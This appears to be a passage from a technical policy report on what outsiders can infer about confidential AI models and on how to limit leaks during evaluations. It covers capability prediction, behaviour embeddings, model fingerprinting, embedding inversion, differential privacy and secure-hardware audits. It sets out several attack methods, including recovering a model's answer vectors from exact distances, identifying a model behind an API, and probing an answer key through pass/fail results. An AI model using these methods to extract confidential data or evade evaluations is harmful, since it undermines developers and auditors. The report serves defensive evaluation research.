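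General scores predict some safety results much better than others. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared 20 models' scores on MMLU with their results on R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell if an AI agent's recorded actions were safe. The correlation was 0.71 with balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe records equal weight, but only 0.16 with specificity, which measures how well a model avoids false alarms. The correlation with specificity had been 0.85 across the first nine models, so a prediction based on those alone would have relied on a pattern that almost disappeared when more models were tested.

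The tools a model can use also matter. Epoch AI found no acceleration on just one measure, WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such restricted conditions. By contrast, a model may do far better on a hacking test than its scores on written questions imply if it can run programs and read the error messages.

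Some abilities also appear quickly because a task has many steps. If an attack takes ten steps and a model succeeds at each 80% of the time, it completes the attack 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the attack 60% of the time. Ruan and colleagues showed that an S-curve fitted to the scores of models only slightly better than chance can sometimes predict such a rise. But on the newest and hardest benchmarks, most models still score near the bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their own method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks, which would make its predictions for a stronger model too low.

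Predictions are least reliable for a model stronger than any before it. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 ways of estimating a model's score on a full benchmark from 50 of its questions. When the new models were similar to earlier ones, a simple regression reduced the error by 37% compared with averaging the 50 results. When the new models were better than all the earlier ones, most methods did no better than the average. This weakness is serious because people most want to know about hidden abilities when a model is the strongest yet. An observer predicting an undisclosed score doesn't even have 50 results from that test.

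### Should developers publish dangerous-capability results?

Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations partly because general scores aren't enough to predict those capabilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes them as tests on proxy tasks that show whether a model is close to a threshold for severe harm. One kind measures how much a model helps a person carry out a difficult or dangerous task.

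The case for keeping the results confidential is that they could help someone choose a model to misuse. Testing six models for their ability to plan an attack would take time and might attract attention, and someone with a published table of results wouldn't need to do it. The risk is greatest with open models, because the user can remove the safeguards and the developer can't withdraw the weights.

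The case for publishing a model's test results is that other people need them to prepare. Companies can't judge how urgently to fix their software if they don't know how well models can attack it, and legislators can't assess a developer's claim that its model is safe. Predictions from general scores are a poor substitute for those results, especially if the developer has removed an ability or added one.

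The more surprising a result is, the more it helps criminals and defenders. If observers expect Model M to complete 24% of the hacking tasks and it actually completes 26%, criminals learn almost nothing from the published figure. If it completes 60%, the figure would be valuable to both groups. Deciding whether to publish is therefore hardest for models that are much more dangerous than observers would predict from their general scores.

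Some developers publish results from tests they keep private. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers biology tests that use both public question sets and private ones, such as a Human Pathogen Capability Test. It reports that the model did no better than other open models of similar ability, which gives someone who wants to misuse a model no reason to choose this one over the alternatives.

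*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, where competitors can gain from working together, but warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share. It also notes that current tests can't rule out a harmful ability. A low score may only mean that the testers didn't find the right prompt or give the model the right tools.

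For most models, the better policy is probably to publish how they compare with available models, with and without safeguards, while keeping the questions, answers and methods private. If a result is surprisingly high, the developer has good reason to tell the government and affected companies first, and publish once they have had time to respond.

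## What do embeddings of behaviour reveal?

A predicted score sums up a model in one number, but the model's answers contain far more information. A behaviour embedding compresses those answers into a vector that an observer can compare with other models' vectors.

### From answers to a map

The most developed method is the data kernel perspective space, which Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, used to predict hidden facts about models. Every model answers the same $m$ prompts, possibly several times each. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector. If a model answered a prompt more than once, the method averages those vectors, which leaves one vector $\bar x_{ij}$ for model $i$ on prompt $j$. The distance between two models is then

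$$D_{ik}=\frac1m\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert \bar x_{ij}-\bar x_{kj}\rVert^2}$$

Finally, a standard technique called multidimensional scaling places each model on a map with only a few dimensions, so that the distances on the map match the original distances as closely as possible.

Suppose the embedding model reduces each answer to a single number, and three models answer two prompts.

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
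|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 1 |
| Model B | 5 | 1 |
| Model M | 2 | 5 |

Without the division by $m$, which only shrinks the map, A is 3 from B and 4 from M, and B is 5 from M, so the map is a right-angled triangle. Real embedding models produce hundreds or thousands of numbers per answer, so the map usually loses some detail.

Helm and colleagues fine-tuned 50 versions of a small Llama model on questions and answers from a public forum to test what neighbours on the map can reveal. The training data for half of the versions included some posts about politics, which stood in for sensitive data. A simple classifier could tell the two halves apart from their positions, and ten prompts about politics worked about as well as 50 on unrelated topics. A version's position predicted only roughly how much political text it was trained on (R-squared of 0.37).

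In another test, on 58 open models, Helm and colleagues predicted each model's toxicity from its nearest neighbour on the map. With enough prompts, this was more accurate than averaging the toxicity of the model's known relatives, meaning the models it was made from, or that were made from it, by fine-tuning or merging.

The map can also expose hidden instructions. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, gave 100 versions of a Mistral model different system prompts, half of which contained one sentence telling the model to prefer natural, time-tested approaches when giving advice. They also set up 120 versions of another model, some of which could search a fictional company's restricted documents. In both cases they identified the altered versions better than chance. With ten well-chosen prompts and 80 labelled versions, the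 error in detecting access to the restricted documents was close to zero.

A few prompts are enough because an observer needs only some of them to bring out the difference. If a share $\rho$ of possible prompts reveals nothing about the property, the chance that $m$ random prompts all miss it is $\rho^m$. With $\rho=0.7$ and ten prompts, that chance is under 3%.

These experiments gave the observer a large advantage, though, because the labelled examples and the model under test were all variants of the same base model. Nobody outside the developer has 80 copies of Model M with known system prompts, and copies of another model might not differ from each other in the same way.

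### Predicting scores from positions

Predicting benchmark scores is a tougher test, because it excludes the target's relatives. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, placed up to 95 models on an eight-dimensional map using their answers to a few benchmark questions. They then fitted a linear relationship between position and full benchmark score, and used it to predict scores for a family of models left out of the fit. The table shows the average error in percentage points for two of their four tests, next to the error from estimating the full score by marking the same few answers.

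| Test | Questions answered | Error from the map | Error from marking the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam | 1 | 11.7 | 42.9 |
| Medical exam | 16 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| Medical exam | 64 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Maths | 1 | 14.7 | 35.3 |
| Maths | 16 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Maths | 64 | 7.0 | 3.9 |

Using the other models' average score as the guess for a model gives an error of 13.1 points on the medical exam and 23.4 on maths. One answer therefore improves little on that guess in medicine but a good deal in maths. When 64 maths answers are available, marking them is clearly better than using the map.

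For a confidential model, it matters more that the map can place a new model without an answer key. If the developer of Model M released the model's position on the map but withheld its scores, an observer with other models' scores could estimate the missing ones. Like predictions from published scores, the estimate would be least reliable if Model M were the strongest model yet, because a score copied from the nearest neighbour can't exceed the best score already known.

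This version of the method requires every model to have answered the same questions, which is rare. In the *Every Eval Ever* collection, 59% of pairs of models have no benchmark in common. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It compares every answer from one model with every answer from the other, and gives more weight to a pair of answers when their questions are similar.

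The new method can predict the model's score on a test it was never given. With answers from half of the tests, its average error was 10.4 points on a suite of 18 tasks and 7.0 on another of 16. A method that used only the table of scores had errors of 10.5 and 9.6. Using the answers improved the predictions by almost nothing on the first suite and a moderate amount on the second. The answers helped more consistently when there were only ten models to learn from, cutting the errors from 13.9 to 12.0 and from 10.9 to 8.1. An observer who already has a long table of scores for many models may gain little by adding an embedding.

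### Family trees

Other researchers have used behaviour to work out which models are related. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed their method from population genetics. They gave models 128 unfinished fragments of maths or code, sampled 32 continuations of each, and compared the first four characters. The similarity between two models is

$$S=\frac{\sum P_1P_2}{\sqrt{\sum P_1^2\;\sum P_2^2}}$$

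where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are how often each model produced a given continuation, and the sums run over all fragments and continuations. Suppose there is one fragment, which one model continues with "then" 75% of the time and "else" 25% of the time, and another model does the reverse. Their similarity is 0.375/0.625, or 0.6. The distance is $-\ln S$, here 0.51, and a standard algorithm from biology turns the distances into a tree.

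Yax and colleagues could check their method on five models descended from Mistral 7B, because the models' makers had published how they were built. The maths fragments reproduced the family tree exactly, while the code fragments gave the right branches but put the root in the wrong place. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, the method mostly grouped families correctly.

It also placed OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models close together. They come from different organisations, but all three learned from versions of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. A short distance can therefore reflect shared training data rather than shared weights. Closed models are harder to place because most of them accept only chat messages, and the interface adds hidden text around the fragment. Yax and colleagues could give the bare fragment to only 14 of the 45 closed models.

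The same distances predicted benchmark scores for families left out of the fit, with an average correlation of 0.68 between predicted and true scores. They explained about 48% of the variation between models, so a prediction for any one model could be far from the true score.

*EmbedLLM* (Zhuang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trained a neural network to produce the vectors instead of calculating them by a fixed rule. The vectors could forecast scores on several benchmarks, and they beat earlier methods at routing, which means choosing the best model for each question. But the network learns all the vectors together, so adding a model requires retraining and can change the other models' vectors. This makes it awkward for an auditor to compare this year's release with last year's.

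Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, avoided the problem. They collected a model's answers to 600 questions from six benchmarks, embedded each answer, joined the vectors end to end, and multiplied the result by a fixed random matrix to shorten it. Adding a model doesn't change the existing vectors. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that such a projection can roughly preserve the distances between models, and the vector length required grows only with the logarithm of the number of models.

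Wu and colleagues built a tree of 305 models this way. It followed the order in which the models came out and the industry's move from one main architecture to another. It also suggested undocumented relationships between models. These are the most interesting result for an observer but the hardest to trust, because there is no published history to check them against.

### Why shared mistakes are better evidence

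Two models can give the correct opening year for a museum because both learned it from reliable sources. If the museum opened in 1903 and both models answer 1897, a common origin explains the match much better.

Li turned this into a test of ancestry, using 400 of the hard factual questions from the study that estimated models' sizes. The hallucination similarity of two models is how often they gave the same answer to questions they both got wrong, excluding refusals. It averaged 2% for models from different companies and was between 30% and 55%, at least 15 times as high, for models known or believed to share weights. Matching right answers are much weaker evidence of shared ancestry. Two models that each know 70% of the facts will both be right on 49% of the questions if their knowledge is independent, and on at most 70% if it is identical.

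Li treats a similarity of 30% or more as a sign of shared weights, provided the models also get mostly the same questions right. A similarity between 10% and 30% suggests a common ancestor, and one below 10% suggests that the developer trained the newer model from scratch or changed it greatly.

| Pair | Same wrong answer | Questions both got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 89% | 9 |
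| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | 13% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro | 10% | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 9% | 33 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 and 2.5 | 2% | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 0% | 15 |

The result for Opus 4 and 4.1 fits Anthropic's description of 4.1 as an update made after pretraining. Most of the other results have no such confirmation, and the counts are small. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave the same wrong answer on three of 33 questions, which is consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 24%. One more match would have moved the pair from "retrained" to "common ancestor". Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had no matches on 15 questions, but a true rate of 15% would produce that result about one time in eleven.

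This matters because the available clues conflict. Nesov took Anthropic's loss curve as a sign that the company keeps training existing base models, while Li's categories put both of these Opus updates among the fresh training runs. The shared-error test has too few errors to settle the question, and Anthropic reduces the number further by training newer models to refuse.

Models can also come to share errors without sharing weights. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 had similarities of 36% to 50% with GPT-4o, a Llama model, a Mistral model and a Qwen model. It can't have been built on the weights of all four, and Li suspects that Baidu trained it on a mixture of other models' outputs. GPT-5 and Grok-4 had a similarity of 38%, based on 21 questions. Li compared roughly 14,000 pairs of models from different companies, so a few high similarities based on so few questions would occur by chance.

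The test requires the specific wrong answers each model gave. Right-or-wrong marks show only that two models failed on the same questions, which may just be the hard ones. Multiple-choice answers are better evidence than marks but much weaker than museum dates. With four options, two models that each pick a wrong answer at random will agree a third of the time, and real models agree more often than that. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did large, accurate models from different companies, so 60% agreement does not prove common ancestry.

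### Which model is behind the API?

Recognising a model already on file is easier than working out which models it was derived from. LLMmap, the best-known tool for this kind of recognition, sends a service a few fixed questions, as *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes. One version uses eight. An embedding model turns each question and answer into vectors, and a trained network combines them into a fingerprint of 384 numbers. The tool then looks for the closest fingerprint in its collection. According to Li, LLMmap identifies the right model among 42 versions more than 95% of the time.

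*Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (2025) used reinforcement learning to choose questions and reached 93.89% accuracy with only three. It also tested a defence, a filter that rewrites the model's answers while keeping their meaning, which greatly reduced LLMmap's success. *AdaptPrint* (2026) addresses services with unknown system prompts and safety filters, but assumes the provider doesn't switch models during the test.

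Customers have a legitimate use for these tools, since a reseller may charge for one model and supply a cheaper one. Li cites a study in which 11 of 31 services offering Llama models gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's original weights. A provider may have compressed the model to save money, so the differences don't prove fraud.

The high accuracy doesn't extend to identifying a model's ancestry. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reran LLMmap on 22 modified models to see whether it could find each one's parent. It ranked the parent first for five models and in the top three for 11. The network learned to tell versions apart, so it probably relies on the same features that fine-tuning changes. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) also describes lineage as hard to infer reliably from black-box access, and reports that methods with access to the weights do much better.

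An auditor who publishes an embedding of an unnamed model should expect somebody to identify it if the model is on sale and the prompts are public. An observer can give the same prompts to every commercial model and look for the match. If Model M has never been released, there is nothing to match it with, but the embedding might still show which older models it resembles.

### Turning a vector back into text

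An embedding of a single answer can reveal the answer's text. Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a model to reconstruct a text from its vector. The model embeds a draft, compares the result with the original vector, corrects the draft and repeats. It recovered 92% of 32-token texts word for word. This works because modern embedding models map very few texts to the same vector, as Helm and colleagues note.

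Keeping the embedding model secret may not be enough to protect the embedded texts. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated vectors from an unknown embedding model into the vector space of a known one without any matched examples, and could then infer some of what the texts were about.

An average over thousands of answers is much safer. A vector of 1,000 numbers at 16 bits each holds 16,000 bits, which is room for about two of Model M's 500-token answers. The average of all 10,000 answers is the same size, so it can't contain them. It shows only general tendencies, such as using formal language.

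Differencing can still undo the protection. If the developer publishes the average over 10,000 answers and then over 9,999 of them, a reader can recover the missing answer's vector by multiplying each average by its count and subtracting. This requires very precise averages. Rounding them to three decimal places would leave errors of up to 10 in each component of the recovered vector, when the components are typically around 0.03.

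The data kernel method's averaging may hide less than a developer expects, because it covers only repeated answers to the same prompt, and most of the experiments used one answer per prompt. In those experiments, the method has a separate vector for every answer before its last step. Releasing all these vectors for Model M would be close to releasing its full outputs, whereas releasing only eight map coordinates would reveal none of the wording.

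### Publishing only the distances

Releasing only Model M's distances from other models would not protect the positions, because the positions are computed from distances. Helm and colleagues point out that when the distances exactly fit a map with a given number of dimensions, multidimensional scaling recovers that map up to a rigid motion. The recovered map may be shifted, turned or reflected, but the distances between models stay the same.

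Anyone who can run open models can also remove that ambiguity. If Model A in the earlier triangle is at (0, 0) and Model B is at (3, 0), then Model M, which is 4 from A and 5 from B, must be at (0, 4) or (0, −4). Its distance from a third known model off the line through A and B determines which. On an eight-dimensional map, nine known models are enough if they don't all lie in a space of fewer dimensions.

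Model M's answers are much harder to recover than its position. With 10,000 prompts and 1,000 numbers per answer, the full table of answers has ten million numbers. Each distance to an open model supplies one equation, so distances to 300 open models can't determine the table.

An auditor who can invent the reference models could recover Model M's vectors one prompt at a time. Suppose the developer returns an exact distance to any set of answers the auditor submits. The auditor tries 1,001 different texts as the answer to prompt 212 and keeps all the other answers fixed. The auditor then subtracts the first squared distance from each of the others, which gives 1,000 linear equations in the 1,000 numbers of Model M's vector for that prompt. If the equations are independent, the auditor can solve them and then try to turn the vector back into words.

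Copying a model takes much more than recovering its answers, and nobody has shown that an embedding released for an audit ever enabled a working copy. The experiments with behaviour embeddings recovered labels, scores and relationships. To copy a model, a competitor would need separate vectors for a very large number of answers, a way to turn the vectors for long answers back into accurate text, and a capable model to train on that text. Distillation from full outputs skips the hardest of these steps, so a competitor would have a reason to start from embeddings only if it couldn't get the outputs, for example because the model had never been released.

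## How far can noise, rounding and secure computation limit the leak?

Noise can hide how Model M answered one question, and secure hardware can hide its weights, but neither does much to hide its size. Before choosing a method, a developer therefore needs to decide whether it wants to protect the weights, the individual answers or a fact about the whole model, such as its size. The evaluator may also have private test questions to protect.

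### Adding noise to a benchmark

On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, changing one right-or-wrong mark moves the accuracy by 0.001. Laplace noise of scale 0.001 therefore makes the score differentially private with $\varepsilon=1$. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points. A score of 70% already has a standard error of about 1.4 points because of the choice of questions, so the noise makes the score almost no less precise.

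Noise can make the scores much less accurate when an auditor wants many of them. Suppose it requests 100 scores that all depend on the same 1,000 marks. If the developer divides the budget evenly, each score gets an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 and needs noise of scale 0.1. The standard deviation is then 14 points, so a model that scored 70% could easily appear to have scored 55% or 85%.

Simple division allows for an extreme case. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, points out that an observer learns the maximum only if all 100 noise values fall on the same side, which has a probability of 1 in $2^{100}$. A developer can ignore such flukes by accepting a tiny probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails. If each of $k$ releases has a parameter of $\varepsilon_0$, the total is then

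$$\varepsilon=\tfrac12 k\varepsilon_0^2+\varepsilon_0\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta)}$$

With 100 releases, a total $\varepsilon$ of 1 and a $\delta$ of one in a million, each release can have an $\varepsilon_0$ of 0.0187 instead of 0.01. Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, does even better because Steinke gives an exact formula for its combined effect across releases.

| Noise and accounting for 100 scores | Standard deviation |
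|---|---|
| Laplace, budget simply divided | 14 points |
| Laplace, tighter formula | 7.6 points |
| Gaussian, exact formula | 4.2 points |

Even 4.2 points of noise is three times the sampling error. With Gaussian noise, the developer can release about 12 scores before the noise matches the sampling error. With a longer test of 10,000 questions, the noise needed for 100 scores falls to 0.42 points, slightly less than the sampling error.

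An auditor might also request the same score repeatedly and average out the noise. The developer can prevent this by storing its first noisy answer and returning it each time, which uses no more of the budget.

### Hiding the size of the whole model

On Li's factual test, a tenfold increase in parameters adds 15.9 points, so doubling a model's size adds 4.8 points, or 48 more right answers out of 1,000. With $\varepsilon=1$, changing one mark can make a published result at most $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely. Changing 48 marks can make it up to $e^{48}$ (about $7\times10^{20}$) times as likely, a limit too loose to hide a doubling in size. The noise would typically shift an estimate of Model M's size by only 2%.

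It would take an error of about 5 points to obscure a twofold difference in model size, and an observer could still make a rough estimate. Models of the same size already differ enough on this test that Li's 90% range extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 points would widen that to a factor of about 5. If the developer published 16 such scores with independent noise, an observer could average them and cut the standard deviation of the noise to 1.25 points.

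*Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2020) sets out a formal way to protect facts about a whole dataset, though it wasn't designed to hide the sizes of AI models. Its examples include a hospital that wants to hide its mortality rate and an insurer whose quotes might reveal how many of its customers are women. Deleting the sensitive column doesn't hide these facts, because other columns correlate with it. Differential privacy doesn't either, because it is meant to let people learn about the group.

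Zhang and colleagues use a framework called Pufferfish. The data's owner lists pairs of statements that an observer should not be able to tell apart, such as "Model M has one trillion parameters" ($s_1$) and "Model M has two trillion" ($s_2$). The owner also lists the assumptions $\theta$ about how the data might have arisen. A method $\mathcal M$ for publishing results from data $X$ meets the standard if, for every pair, every $\theta$ and every set $T$ of results,

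$$\Pr[\mathcal M(X)\in T\mid s_1,\theta]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\mathcal M(X)\in T\mid s_2,\theta]+\delta$$

and the same holds with $s_1$ and $s_2$ swapped. One general method measures how far the published figure tends to move when the secret changes, and adds Laplace noise in proportion. If doubling Model M's size moves its score by 4.8 points, noise of scale 4.8 points gives $\varepsilon=1$. Readers would pay for this. If every developer added that much noise, two models 10 points apart would appear in the wrong order about one time in eight.

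The general method can be too slow for large datasets, so Zhang and colleagues also give faster methods for special cases. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (Chen, 2022) tested related methods against a real attack on dataset properties. These methods weakened the attack and kept the results much more useful than a crude extension of differential privacy to large groups did.

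The weakness of a Pufferfish guarantee is that it depends on the owner's assumptions, $\theta$, whereas differential privacy holds whatever the observer knows. To use Pufferfish, Model M's developer would have to know how scores vary with size, and the experts don't agree on that. Li's estimate of Claude Sonnet 4's size is about an eighth of Nikolić's lower bound. A developer who badly wants to hide a model's size would do better to leave out the factual score.

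### Limiting what repeated submissions reveal

Contest organisers need to protect the answer key from people who submit repeatedly. On a test of 500 yes-or-no questions, someone could submit 100 sets of random answers, keep the 50 or so that got at least half right, and take a majority vote on each question. The vote would score about 60% on that test but only 50% on new questions.

Blum and Hardt (2015) showed in *The Ladder* that rounding scores is a poor defence against this attack. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, but the attack works even when rounding errors are as large as $1/\sqrt n$ on a test of $n$ questions, which is 4.5 percentage points for 500 questions.

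The Ladder, an alternative to the ordinary leaderboard, reports a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of one point and a best score of 70%, an entry that scores 70.8% still shows as 70%, and one that scores 71.3% shows as 71%. A contestant can climb at most 100 one-point steps, however many entries they submit, so they can't learn much about the key from the scores. In the worst case, the error on an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while the Ladder's grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of that number.

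Blum and Hardt also made a version of the Ladder that sets the margin automatically with a statistical test. They ran it on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the ranking hardly changed. This shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest, but this contest had little overfitting to prevent. In a separate simulation of the random-guessing attack, Kaggle's scores were badly inflated, while the Ladder's stayed close to the truth.

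Contestants can get round the limit by opening more accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. The organiser can instead run one Ladder for each place in the ranking, a method that doesn't depend on who owns which account.

The Ladder suits a contest better than a safety audit. If a new version of Model M refuses fewer dangerous requests than the last one, its score falls, but the Ladder keeps showing the old score, so an auditor would miss the decline that the audit was meant to detect.

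The reusable holdout avoids this problem by comparing two sets of data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed it for analysts who have one dataset to work with and another, the holdout, that they can't see. A benchmark would need a public set of questions and a private one. If Model M scores 80.0% on the public set and 79.6% on the private set, the system returns 80.0%, so the developer learns only that the two scores are close. If it scores 70% on the private set instead, the system returns roughly 70%, with some noise. The system gives a limited number of these noisy answers, then stops answering. The threshold for "close" is also noisy, so nobody can find it exactly.

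Most honest checks use none of the budget, so the number of queries the system can answer grows exponentially with the size of the private set. If the two sets are equally hard, a large gap between the scores is also a sign of contamination, so the evaluator spends its budget on the results that matter most. If the private set is much harder, honest results will use up the budget too.

### Coarser scores, and fewer of them

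Developers can also publish less without adding any noise. For one of Model M's 500-question benchmarks, the simplest limits compare as follows.

| Limit | What still gets out | What an auditor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Round to the nearest point | At most 6.7 bits instead of 9 | Very small changes |
| Report a five-point band | At most 4.3 bits | The difference between 71% and 74% |
| Report only pass or fail | 1 bit | How close the result was |
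| Allow 20 scores in total | At most 180 bits | The chance to follow up a surprise |
| Fix the list of tests in advance | The scores on that list | Tests the developer didn't expect |

Rounding scores to the nearest point barely affects a size estimate, because half a point on Li's test changes the estimate by about 7%. Reporting only a ten-point band would leave a fourfold range of possible sizes. That might satisfy a developer, but customers would find it hard to choose between models.

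Bands and pass marks also give little protection against an auditor who chooses the questions. Suppose the developer reveals only whether Model M got at least 250 of 500 questions right. The auditor finds a set that Model M fails and another that it passes, then changes the first into the second by swapping one question at a time. At some point a swap turns a fail into a pass. Model M must have got exactly 249 questions right in the set before that swap, and it must have got the removed question wrong. The auditor can now put any new question in that place, and the result shows whether Model M got it right.

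A fixed list of tests stops this, and a cap on the number of scores slows it down. With a fixed list, though, a developer who knows the tests can train for them. The evaluator can reduce this risk by announcing what it will measure but keeping the questions secret. Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend this combination in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* and compare it to the SAT, the American college admissions test. The College Board publishes the SAT's specifications and studies of how well it predicts university grades, but keeps the live questions confidential. Truong and colleagues also review economic models in which some randomness in the scoring discourages people from gaming a test.

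Keeping test questions secret from an AI developer is harder than keeping them secret from a student, because an evaluator who tests Model M through the API sends every question to the developer's servers. The developer could store the questions and later train on them. The evaluator could ask for the weights instead, but the developer would almost certainly refuse.

### Testing a model without seeing it

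Secure hardware can protect both the weights and the questions during an evaluation. The processor encrypts everything in a protected area of memory, called an enclave, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses the key to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. The developer and the evaluator both check this signed fingerprint, called an attestation, before the developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions.

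In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) built a system that offers five arrangements. Three rely on trusting the model's owner, the owner of the questions, or a third party. The fourth uses secure hardware, on which the language model Llama 2 7B ran about 1% slower than on a trusted third party's machine.

The fifth is secure multi-party computation, in which the two sides exchange scrambled data. It doesn't require trust in a chip maker, but it took 12.3 seconds per question instead of 0.05, about 230 times as long. The full test of 5,153 questions would have taken nearly 18 hours and moved 199,000 gigabytes between the two machines. Both sides also have to know the model's architecture, so this method reveals Model M's parameter count before anyone sees a score.

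The cost of secure computation depends heavily on the hardware. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used enclaves that work only with ordinary processors, not with the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run AI models. Their prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a GPU. They also had to compress the model, which scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on the GPU. An auditor would want to know whether customers were getting the compressed or the uncompressed version.

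Newer chips have removed most of this overhead. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a slowdown of 1% to 3% for well-configured systems running language models on Nvidia's B200 GPUs, and 30% to 40% with standard software. They work for the company Confidential.ai and tested only speed. Security may be the bigger worry, because designers have tended to accept weaker resistance to physical attacks in return for low overhead, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). This matters if one of the two parties owns the building where the machine is kept.

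In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used the newest system to run a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave. They tested it on private questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The questions covered topics such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them. A second test used private questions from Singapore's AI safety institute. An earlier trial, in 2024, used only GPT-2, an old model, and five rows of data.

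The design lets the developer black out secret parts of its program. The enclave checks that those parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. But rewriting Gemini to meet this rule was too much work, and AVERI, the research institute that ran the AILuminate test, accepted that it couldn't inspect all of the code.

Google, which was not supposed to see the questions, also owned the cloud service and helped to verify the attestation. The protection assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't collude against a user. The pilot shows that two organisations can run such a test, but AVERI still had to trust Google a good deal.

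The enclave is meant to return only aggregate figures, but in the pilot AVERI's staff decrypted the model's full outputs and judged them by hand. This suited the test because harmful replies are hard to mark automatically. AVERI could have got answers from the same model through the public API anyway, but disclosing full outputs would matter much more for an unreleased model.

### Proving a score

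Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer show that a score is correct without revealing the model's weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short value that is tied to the weights but doesn't reveal them. It then runs the test and produces a proof, which anyone can check quickly, that a model with those weights got the stated score.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proved evaluation results for several kinds of small model. The simplest way to publish the proofs exposes every answer, which others could use to train a copy. An extra proof can hide the answers and show only the accuracy, though it still reveals the model's general architecture. A customer can later ask for proof that a particular reply came from the weights that were evaluated. For a language model with 250,000 parameters, each proof took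 46 minutes, and each new token needs its own proof.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, report 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, and less than half a second to check the result. That is a large improvement in two and a half years, but the new figure isn't quite comparable with the earlier one. The 131 seconds covers the main operations, which Liang and colleagues timed separately on inputs of 512 tokens. Model M would be about 77 times larger than the model they used.

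In this method, the developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the questions, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. But the developer has to see the questions to produce the proof, so the auditor can't count on them staying secret for the next test.

| Method | Weights | Architecture | Private questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Released |
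| Multi-party computation | Hidden | Known to both sides | Hidden | Released |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Hidden | At least partly known | Developer sees them | Released |

The last column shows why none of these methods can replace noise or coarser scores. TRUCE sends its results to a public leaderboard, and *Attestable Audits* publishes them in a permanent log. A verified score may be more useful than an unverified one for estimating Model M's size, because the observer knows the developer didn't make it up. Liang and colleagues also suggest that an auditor could request the model's loss on a single text, to test whether the model had memorised it. The proof would then verify a number that the developer might worry about leaking.

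The methods work well together. The software in an enclave could add the noise, count the queries and refuse any request beyond the limit. Both sides would have checked the code beforehand, so the auditor would never see the exact score and the developer couldn't choose a convenient noise value.

### Releasing only yes or no

Nuclear arms inspectors have a stricter version of the same problem. They need to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but the country that owns it can't let them learn how it works. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a check that reveals only whether the object matches a warhead already accepted as genuine.

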